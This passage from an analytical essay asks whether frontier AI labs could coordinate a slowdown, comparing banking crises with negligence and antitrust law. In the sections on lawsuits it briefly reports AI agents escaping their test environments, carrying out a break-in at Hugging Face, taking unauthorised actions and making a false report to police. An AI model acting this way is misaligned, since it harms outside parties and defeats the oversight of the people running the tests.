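| OpenAI pauses some training, July and August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models, and longer on its largest run | Demand for GPT-6 Astra exceeded its computing capacity in September |
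| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Several weeks of riskier training, and work on new features | Record stock market debut in November |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its planned October release | The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks before its next run | Too early to know |

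Just after its summer pause, OpenAI had so many people using GPT-6 Astra that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A lab with more demand than it can serve may not lose many customers by releasing its next model a few weeks late.

The delays brought some praise too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August pause a positive sign. Altman said in September that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). No board is known to have punished an executive for any of these delays. Rajan's banking model would predict this after a common shock, so we can't infer from it how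 a board would treat a leader who slowed down in a calmer year.

The labs might also have done even better without the delays, but no one can observe that. They presumably chose delays they could tolerate. The two leading labs had similar accidents and held back some work in the same months, so neither slowed down entirely alone. If Anthropic had trained at full speed all summer while OpenAI paused, OpenAI might have lost much more.

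Sacks was therefore right that labs can slow down without waiting for the government, at least for a few weeks. Leaders who say that slowing alone is too damaging usually mean a longer slowdown. The events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about that, and no lab has yet tested the risk of stopping for even one year. According to the AI Futures Project's estimates, the delays that labs have shown they can withstand are too short to make much difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

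## How have banks managed to hold back together?

A slowdown lasting years would need several labs to take part. Banks have faced a smaller version of this problem, in which any bank that took a sensible precaution alone would have looked weak. They have sometimes solved it by acting together, usually because a public body organised the precaution or helped pay for it.

### Dividends in two crises

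A bank has more capital to absorb losses if it keeps its profits instead of paying them out to shareholders. Large banks went on paying dividends in 2007 and 2008, while their mortgage losses grew and some were searching for new capital. Lehman Brothers raised its dividend by 13 per cent in January 2008, less than eight months before it filed for bankruptcy.

Investors tend to treat a dividend cut as bad news, so even a sound bank has reason to avoid one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 banks are weak, and 80 of the weak banks and 45 of the sound ones cut their dividends. An investor who sees a bank cut should raise their estimate of the chance that it is weak from 10 per cent to 64 per cent (80 in 125). If all 1,000 banks cut at once, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. A joint cut therefore protects a bank's reputation, much as a common shock does in Rajan's model.

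Shareholders of a shaky bank also have a simpler reason to want dividends. If the bank fails, its creditors will have trouble recovering cash that shareholders have already received. The dividends banks paid in 2007 and 2008 therefore don't prove that bankers worried about how a cut would look.

In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked all of the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, not to pay dividends or buy back shares until at least 1 October, and in July it extended the request until 2021, according to The Corner's *ECB's Extended No-Dividend Recommendation*. The recommendation was not binding, but most banks followed it. A third recommendation, in December, allowed small payments until the following September.

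The money the banks kept seems to have helped borrowers. Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza (2023), in *A new tool in the box*, found that lending to companies was about 2.2 percentage points stronger at banks that complied than at banks the request did not affect. The difference was larger for small and medium-sized companies that the pandemic had hit hardest, and the banks did not take greater risks. SUERF's *On the effectiveness of dividend restrictions as supervisory policy tool* reports that the difference in lending had disappeared by the fourth quarter of 2020. These results do not show whether acting together protected the banks' reputations.

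Acting together did not protect shareholders. British banks cancelled their dividends on 31 March 2020 at their regulator's request, and HSBC's shares fell by almost a tenth the next day, possibly just because investors wanted the income. The Corner also warned that long blanket bans could make it more expensive for banks to raise capital, especially well-capitalised ones. A sound bank gives up a dividend it could afford, partly so that weaker banks can stop paying without attracting attention.

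On 15 March 2020, the eight largest US banks jointly announced through their trade association that they would suspend share buybacks, but they kept paying dividends. In June the Federal Reserve capped large banks' quarterly dividends at the amount they had paid in the previous quarter or their average quarterly profit over the past year, whichever was lower.

The second limit depended on each bank's own profits, so it did less than the ECB's request to hide which banks were weak. When Wells Fargo had to cut its quarterly dividend from 51 cents a share to 10 while JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup kept theirs, everyone could see that Wells Fargo was in trouble.

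### Borrowing without looking desperate

The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to banks that are short of cash. A prudent bank might borrow there early to avoid having to sell assets in a hurry. But if depositors and lenders find out, they may conclude that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their money. The Fed kept borrowers' names secret, but the press had exposed some banks that took central bank loans. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) mentions a report that Deutsche Bank had used the window in August 2007. It also mentions the BBC's disclosure that Northern Rock had received emergency funds from the Bank of England, and that disclosure contributed to Northern Rock's collapse.

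In August 2007 the Fed halved the extra interest it charged on loans from its discount window and announced that it would regard borrowing there as a sign of strength, but few banks borrowed. Four of the largest, Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wachovia, then borrowed $500 million each on the same day to set an example. Three of them said publicly that they had cheaper ways to raise money. This probably made the example less useful to banks that needed a loan, since it drew attention to the fact that these three did not.

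In December the Fed tried a different approach, the Term Auction Facility. It offered a fixed sum every two weeks, starting at $20 billion, and banks bid the interest rate they were willing to pay. The highest bidders won, but all paid the lowest winning rate. Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, point out that banks used the auction but avoided the discount window, even though both had the same borrowing requirements.

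The auction was designed so that borrowing would reveal less about a bank. No bank could take more than a tenth of the money, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. Winners received the money three days later instead of the same day, so taking part did not suggest that a bank needed cash that afternoon. The banks also approached the Fed as a group, and their own bids set the rate.

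Armantier and colleagues also used the auctions to measure the stigma of the window. Suppose the window charges 2.25 per cent. A bank that bids 2.25 and loses can still borrow from the window at 2.25, so it has no reason to bid more unless it wants to avoid the window. In 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008, 56 per cent of bids were above the window's rate, by an average of 44 basis points (0.44 percentage points). On a $1 billion loan for 28 days, that comes to about $340,000 in extra interest. After Lehman Brothers failed, the average rose to 143 basis points.

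These figures measure, in money, how much banks feared being seen to take a precaution, and such measurements are very rare in research on herding. Other results suggest that banks feared being identified. Armantier and colleagues found that banks in the New York district, where the Fed's weekly totals cover many banks and so reveal less about any one of them, were about 20 per cent less likely to bid above the window's rate. Foreign banks were almost twice as likely to do so.

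Researchers did not find that banks became less reluctant to use the discount window after more of their peers had used it. This does not necessarily count against the idea that sharing the blame helps, because the borrowers' names were secret and investors could not see that other banks were borrowing too. The auction solved this problem by guaranteeing in advance that no bank would borrow alone.

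The banks' fear also differed from the one in Scharfstein and Stein's model. They feared losing their funding, which would have hurt them even if nobody was judging their managers' ability. This suggests that the closest equivalent in AI would be a lab losing investors or customers over a delay.

The auctions ended in March 2010, but *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) found clear evidence that discount window stigma continued after the crisis, despite new policies and more borrowing.

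### Nine banks in one room

On 13 October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large US banks to Washington and asked them all to accept public capital. A bank that took the money alone would have signalled that it might fail. All nine agreed that day, and the Treasury announced the programme the next morning. The banks would receive $125 billion in total, ranging from $2 billion for State Street to $25 billion each for Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

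Some of the executives said they didn't need the money. According to Paulson's notes for the meeting, which the Treasury later released, a bank that opted out would be left exposed, and its regulator would require it to raise capital anyway. The stronger banks had little choice but to protect the weaker ones by taking the money.

The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the plan raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by about $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of between $21 billion and $44 billion. The government also guaranteed new bank debt that day, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the joint announcement. JPMorgan Chase's shareholders seem to have been left worse off, which would make sense if investors had already known that the bank was stronger than the others.

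The cover lasted only until banks began to leave. The original nine had all joined on the same day, but nobody had arranged for them to leave together. In June 2009 the Treasury let ten large banks repay their capital, including five of the nine. Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo kept theirs until December, and by then having public money was embarrassing again. Armantier and colleagues mention that some recipients came to suffer from "TARP stigma", named after the Troubled Asset Relief Program that paid for the rescue.

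### A promise that depended on 500 banks

Holding back can also mean not withdrawing money. In August 1982 Mexico ran out of dollars to pay its foreign debts, most of which it owed to commercial banks. According to *1982* (2023), a history based partly on interviews with the people who managed the crisis, defaults by Mexico and the other main Latin American borrowers would have bankrupted the Western banking sector. The banks as a group needed to keep lending so that Mexico could keep paying, but each bank would have preferred to take its own money out and leave the lending to others.

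The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, normally assumed that private lenders would do their part, but it made them commit first when Mexico needed about $8.25 billion for 1983. The IMF would lend $1.3 billion and governments about $2 billion, which left $5 billion for the banks. The IMF's *The Mexican Crisis* describes how its managing director, Jacques de Larosière, met 17 major banks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 16 November and told them he would not submit the IMF's loan for approval until he had their commitments in writing.

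This conditional commitment put strong pressure on the banks because Mexico owed them about $10 billion in interest for 1983 and had little chance of paying it without the IMF programme. By lending another $5 billion, the banks would in effect get about $5 billion of their interest in cash and add the rest to Mexico's debt. If they refused, they might get almost nothing.

The difficulty was getting the small banks to join. The plan asked each bank to raise its lending to Mexico by 7 per cent. A bank that had lent $1.4 million would have to lend about $100,000 more, and could expect roughly $200,000 in interest if its loan was typical. If it refused and the others signed, it would keep the full $200,000 instead of netting $100,000 after the new lending. Its own contribution was far too small to affect whether the plan succeeded.

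De Larosière therefore proposed going ahead without waiting for every bank, once they had pledged 95 per cent of the $5 billion, which he called a "critical mass". The banks wanted nearer 70 per cent, and they settled on 90. By the deadline of 23 December they had signed for $4.32 billion, or 86 per cent. He went ahead anyway because other pledges were on their way. That was probably sensible, but it also showed that his threshold was negotiable.

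Regulators removed one of the banks' excuses for not lending. Supervisors would normally criticise a bank for lending more to a country that couldn't pay. On the day of the New York meeting, the Federal Reserve said it would not criticise such loans if they supported an IMF programme, and European and Japanese regulators later gave similar assurances. Several governments also pressed their own banks to sign.

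Japanese banks had lent more to Mexico than those of any other country except the United States, but by mid-January they had pledged very little. The IMF history concludes that they were never likely to refuse. They wanted to be sure that small American and European banks would share the burden before they committed. Players in an assurance game behave this way, and outsiders could easily mistake the delay for a refusal.

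The last of the 526 participating banks signed on 15 March 1983. The 25 largest lenders provided just over $2 billion, the next 75 provided about $2 billion more, and it took over 400 more to provide the final $1 billion. An unknown number of very small lenders never signed, and a few large banks covered their share.

The arrangement kept Mexico from defaulting, but it became harder to repeat. By the middle of the decade banks could sell their loans to other investors, and the IMF notes that this market, though still small, was giving smaller banks a way out. Companies that act together can also easily make an outsider pay for their cooperation. Mexico paid the banks interest more than 2 percentage points above the usual benchmark, plus large fees.

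### The Vienna Initiative

Western European banks faced a similar problem after Lehman Brothers failed. They owned many of the banks in central and eastern Europe and had funded a lending boom there with money borrowed cheaply at home. The European Investment Bank's *Ten years of the Vienna Initiative* (2019) explains that leaving looked reasonable for each bank individually. But if many had left at once, they would have damaged those economies enough to wipe out much of the value of their own investments there.

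This time the banks themselves asked for coordinated action. Six of them, including Raiffeisen, Erste and UniCredit, wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20 on 27 November 2008. The resulting Vienna Initiative brought them together in early 2009 with international lenders, regulators, and the governments of the banks' home countries and the countries where they lent. Banks signed letters for one country at a time, promising to keep their money there and support their subsidiaries. In return they could apply for part of a €24.5 billion package from public lenders, who also monitored whether the banks kept their promises.

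*Taming the herd?* (De Haas, Korniyenko and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 350 banks in the region. Domestic and foreign banks alike cut their lending sharply during the crisis, but foreign banks that had joined the initiative were relatively stable lenders. The paper found no evidence that these banks kept their promises in one country by withdrawing money from another where they had promised nothing.

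Banks that already intended to stay had more reason to sign, so the letters may explain only part of why banks stayed. But *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism* (Glocker and Url, 2025) found that banks with weaker finances were more likely to join. We would normally expect such banks to cut lending more than others, which makes their stability more impressive. They may also have stayed because of the public money rather than the promises. Earlier studies reached mixed conclusions about whether lending in the region held up better overall, and Boris Vujčić, who chaired the initiative, wrote that we will never know what would have happened without it.

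Signing seems to have calmed investors, although it could have become a mark of weakness, like borrowing at the discount window, if weak banks were the most likely to sign. Glocker and Url studied the daily share prices of 55 Western European banks and found that, before the initiative, investors had been treating the banks that later joined as a group to avoid. The initiative's announcements weakened this tendency. A bank that signed was admitting that it might need help, but it also showed that help was available and that its rivals had promised not to pull out.

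### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who convened it | What the banks stood to gain or lose | Could outsiders see who took part? | Where it leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area dividends, 2020 | ECB | Good relations with their supervisor | Yes | The extra lending faded within the year |
| Term Auction Facility, 2007–2010 | Federal Reserve | Secured loans without the stigma | No, the Fed withheld names until December 2010 | The discount window kept its stigma |
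| Public capital, 2008 | US Treasury and regulators | Capital and guarantees, or pressure if they refused | Yes | Banks left at different times |
| Loans to Mexico, 1982–1983 | IMF and central banks | Repayment by Mexico, and lenient supervision | The organisers could | Some small lenders never signed |
| Vienna Initiative, 2009 | Six banks, then public lenders and governments | Public funding, and the value of their subsidiaries | Yes, through published commitments | Many banks in the region stayed out |

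In each case someone could offer the banks something they wanted or threaten them with something they feared. Even the Vienna Initiative, which banks started, relied on public money. The closest to an exception came in March 2020, when the eight US banks jointly suspended buybacks. But the pandemic had already made saving cash look obviously wise, and the banks did not suspend their dividends.

Acting at the same time mattered most where investors could have singled out whoever went first, as with the nine banks in 2008. In Mexico the banks signed over several months, which worked because their promises took effect only as part of a larger deal. Having few banks made negotiating easier but was not essential. De Larosière began with 17 banks and ended with 526, although recruiting the last 400 took a great deal of effort and brought in a fifth of the money.

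Publicity could help or hurt. The Vienna banks wanted investors to know they had promised to stay, whereas the auction worked partly because outsiders could not tell who had borrowed. In both cases the organisers could check what each bank was doing. A joint step seems to need someone, though not necessarily the public, who can see whether the participants comply.

An end date made the sacrifice easier to accept. The ECB asked for six months at first and extended the period twice, which may have been easier for banks than agreeing to 18 months at the start. But once investors expect extensions, they stop seeing the request as temporary, and the warnings about the cost of capital become more serious.

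All five joint efforts began after a crisis was visible. None persuaded banks to hold back during a boom, when their shareholders were still making money and people could still disagree about whether there was any danger. Labs that wanted to slow down before a catastrophe would be attempting something harder. The banking cases are therefore better evidence that a group can act together after a shared crisis than that it can do so without one.

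### Who could bring the labs together?

Central banks lent to and supervised every bank that mattered, so they could reward those that cooperated and punish those that refused. They also wanted the joint step to succeed, since a banking collapse would have been their failure too. No single body has both that much power over AI labs and such a clear interest in slowing them. What follows is inferred from the banking cases, since nobody has yet tried to convene the labs in this way.

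For American labs, the US government comes closest to filling the coordinating role. It buys their products, can pass laws that bind them all and can control which foreign companies receive advanced chips, which is why the employees who signed the July statement turned to it. But Bessent's view that a pause is impossible because China won't pause suggests that some senior officials would not want the role. The government also has much less influence over Chinese labs. The Vienna Initiative had to work across borders too, and it did so by including the governments on both sides.

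Companies that supply computing could force a lab to slow down, whatever it thought of an agreement, by refusing to sell it chips or rent it data centers. But those suppliers earn more when labs build faster, and some compete with their customers. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic while developing rival models. Letting such a supplier decide when labs should slow down would create the same kind of conflict of interest as letting one of the nine banks run the rescue.

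Investors could make restraint safer for a lab's leader by promising not to punish a delay that rivals matched. But they have no duty to people outside the company, and a lab could look for money elsewhere. An industry body like the one Hassabis proposed in July might check what labs were doing and publish the results. To fill the role that the Federal Reserve or the IMF played for banks, it would also need the power to withhold something every lab wanted.

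## How does the law treat companies that move together?

American courts can already order a lab to pay damages or change its practices. Negligence law gives a lab a partial defence if it took the same precautions as its peers, but it may have broken antitrust law if it agreed with them to slow down.

### The tugs without radios

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. The best-known American decision on whether it can defend itself by showing that its peers did the same is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Weather stations had broadcast a warning by radio. Masters of other tugs heard it and took shelter, but the radios on these two tugs belonged to the crew and weren't working. Only one tug line supplied its vessels with radios at the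 time.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Some precautions matter so much, he added, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Strictly, the case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have applied its reasoning to negligence in general.

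In negligence law, following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can reject that evidence. Being less careful than its peers would count against a lab, while being more careful would strengthen its defence, though it could still lose. A lab that kept pace with its peers could cite their conduct in its defence, which is a weak legal version of sharing the blame. No court has yet decided such a case about a frontier lab, so applying negligence law this way is an inference.

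In a 1947 case, Hand suggested that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a properly isolated test environment costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion break-in from 10 to 4 per cent. It prevents $60 million of expected harm, so by Hand's formula a lab should have one even if no other lab does.

The formula is much harder to apply to speed. A six-week delay that cost a lab $2 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of a $1 trillion accident by more than 0.2 percentage points, but nobody can measure the risk that precisely. A plaintiff would do better to point to a missing safeguard than to argue that the lab should have moved more slowly.

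A jury also has reasons to give the labs' common practice less weight than that of other industries. Barge owners hired the tugs and could have insisted on radios, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Companies have less commercial reason to protect strangers than customers, so their common practice is a poorer guide to what is reasonable. Herding weakens the evidence further, because if four labs copied a fifth's decision to skip a precaution, a jury would have one lab's judgment that it was unnecessary, not five independent ones.

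The tug line that did supply radios helped show that the others could have. Similarly, a lab that adopts a new safeguard makes it harder for its rivals to argue that the safeguard is impractical. This gives Amodei's Race to the Top some legal force, but it also gives labs a reason to hope that no lab is the first to adopt a new safeguard.

### California sues one lab, and nonprofits sue five

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days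 later.

OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be picking on it over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI was trying to share the blame, and its claim has some truth, since Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. But if every major lab had identified the problem before July, it is harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

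The suit tests Hand's rule only indirectly, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares, rather than negligence. Part of his case is that OpenAI misled the public. Other labs' behaviour should matter little to that claim, because the question is whether OpenAI did what it said it did. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

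Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. But California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a violation, and if the court counted 5 million people that way, the total would be $25 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could affect its pace more than a modest fine would.

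Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes a series of incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Because they are suing all five companies, none of them can argue that it was singled out.

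A court-ordered freeze on all five would amount to a coordinated pause that none of them had agreed to. No leader would have to explain to a board why the company had stopped alone. But it would be an extraordinary order for a state judge to make, and foreign labs would remain free to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the filing, when no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

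The nonprofits also quote the executives' warnings about catastrophic harm. A leader who voices doubts in public gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise the leader to say less, which would make it harder for rivals to learn of the leader's private doubts.

### Does Europe's code reward a lab for matching others?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a lab lighten some duties by comparing a new model with an existing one, but only in limited circumstances. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a lab may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, and then skip the usual evaluation of that risk by independent outsiders.

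The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the lab must know enough about that model to make the comparison. Labs have that knowledge about their own models but rarely about a rival's. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no other known feature that would make it more dangerous.

A lab releasing its most capable model yet would struggle to meet those conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk system, but under the European code a lab has to match a model that is already acceptably safe, so it can't use a careless rival to justify weaker safeguards.

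### When rivals agree to slow down

Negligence law gives labs some protection for behaving alike, but antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, so judges condemn them without considering any justification.

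Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as per se illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that labs in a coordinated pause would be rivals promising one another to hold back their products. A promise to pause is more likely to work if the labs commit firmly, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

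Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the years of litigation before a ruling.

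The possible damages are large because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose a joint slowdown cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. Their loss would be $360 million, and the labs would owe almost $1.1 billion.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They filed the case six days after Amodei's essay and the endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through those public statements, and that paying customers will get less for their money. The four want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They did not sue Meta, whose chief executive had rejected an industry-wide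 slowdown.

The plaintiffs do not oppose every way of slowing AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. This concession is sensible because American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

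Plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that they must allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Four executives who say that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything. Hassabis's comment that "the details need working through" suggests that they had not settled any terms.

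An older case helps the plaintiffs more. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court held that companies can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a plan that they know depends on everyone taking part. The plaintiffs could compare Amodei's essay to that letter. They could also cite Altman's remark about private discussions, which he made the day before the essay.

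But the distributors changed their terms, whereas it is unclear what the labs changed. Nobody announced a common limit or a date, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in November. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, which means estimating how good their chatbots would otherwise have been. So the case seems weak, though a joint halt with definite terms would make a much stronger one. No court is known to have ruled on it yet.

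### Copying without agreeing

A company that watches its competitors and independently decides to copy them has not broken Section 1. Courts call this *conscious parallelism* and tolerate it even when it raises prices, partly because a judge can hardly order a company to ignore its rivals.

Recent cases about pricing software show how important the agreement is. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City alleged that casino hotels raised room rates by relying on the same algorithm. The district courts dismissed both complaints, but Mealey's *Antitrust, Algorithms, And AI* notes that courts have disagreed about other claims of this kind. Labs that each consulted the same outside evaluator might face similar arguments.

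Herding could therefore be legal where an agreement is not. If every lab slowed down because it saw the others slowing down, subscribers would get the same slower progress as under a signed agreement, but they would have no claim under Section 1. The table shows roughly how the risk varies, and its second and third rows are the least certain.

| What the labs do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
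| One slows down, and the others see this and decide to slow too | Low | They have made no agreement |
| One publicly promises to slow if its rivals do | Uncertain | Regulators may see an invitation to collude |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Moderate | One lab's failed test limits another lab's output |
| They sign a pact to pause | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
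| All obey a law that requires a pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The risk to public promises matters because, in an assurance game, a conditional commitment can be enough to end a race. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. An executive had said on a call with stock analysts that the company would compete less aggressively on price if its only rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted.

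Anthropic made a conditional offer of its own in June 2026, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Its reason was safety, and no regulator is known to have objected. Still, the Valassis case shows that a company can face legal trouble for making a conditional offer in public.

Private conversations are risky too, because plaintiffs can use them to argue that parallel behaviour was coordinated. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he wanted to make sure AI companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). If the labs are in an information cascade, a frank talk between their leaders might end it, but a careful lawyer would probably advise them against having that talk.

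Antitrust law may explain why labs have no pact to slow down, but it can't explain why no lab has slowed down alone for long. A lab that decides by itself to stop training makes no agreement with its competitors, so leaders still need another reason for keeping pace.

### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies later seem to have wanted a broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them asking Congress and regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies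 were trying to protect themselves from competition.

Other officials were no more welcoming. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter safety rules and permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want permission to coordinate in case Congress never passes rules. But both requests would also suit companies that hoped to write the rules themselves.

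Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao called the request "a ruse" in the Washington Monthly. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they favour finding another way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides leadership.

Altman's position partly supports the critics. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait" for an exemption or legislation before starting work. He seems to have meant work that would give the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, such as admitting outside evaluators, which a lab can do alone. His remark doesn't show that the labs could safely agree on a common speed without an exemption.

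Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty has already limited cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only those already public. In comments to federal regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics cited an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hold back joint work on unreleased models. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether labs can collaborate on safety standards. But a lab also has a commercial reason to hide an unreleased model from its closest rival, so it's hard to know how much the law matters.

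Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and did not report how many, so their answers are more useful for the arguments than as a measure of specialist opinion.

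Several suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reassure a lab's board, but it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead thinks a law requiring labs to stop at set danger thresholds is the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon.

### Who would profit from a joint slowdown?

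Investors could first react to the 12 September statements on Monday the 14th. Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent and AMD 4 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Some of the chipmakers' largest customers did better. Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reported that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta about 1.4 per cent. Amazon was down about 1.6 per cent.

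The analyst Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big technology companies could stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they had. This fits the BIS estimate that competition pushes AI investment well above the best level for society. If both are right, a joint slowdown would save the companies from wasting money, and shareholders could gain without anyone paying more for AI.

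The subscribers who sued would say the same gain comes at customers' expense, because rivals that agree to spend less on improving their products keep more of what customers pay and give them less in return. In the spending contest described earlier, both companies would keep more if they cut back together, while their customers would pay as much as before. Those customers would lose something only if the extra spending was making the product better, so both readings could be partly right.

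Meta's rise doesn't settle the matter, because it might have reflected either lower spending across the industry or slower rivals. The analyst Dan Ives argued that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors expected OpenAI to profit from a cartel. But SoftBank also has large investments in chips, so its share price is a poor guide to how investors valued OpenAI. Anthropic's shares did not start trading until November.

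Little of this is strong evidence, because a lot else happened that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. The gains for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are also based on morning prices and may not have lasted until the close.

Investors may not have believed in the slowdown either. Luria didn't, since no lab had announced a halt to training. If investors put the chance of a real slowdown at 10 per cent, a 2 per cent rise in Alphabet's shares would imply that a real slowdown would make the company 20 per cent more valuable. That seems too much, so either investors took the leaders more seriously than Luria did or something else moved the price.

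## How could a pause or conditional commitment be designed?

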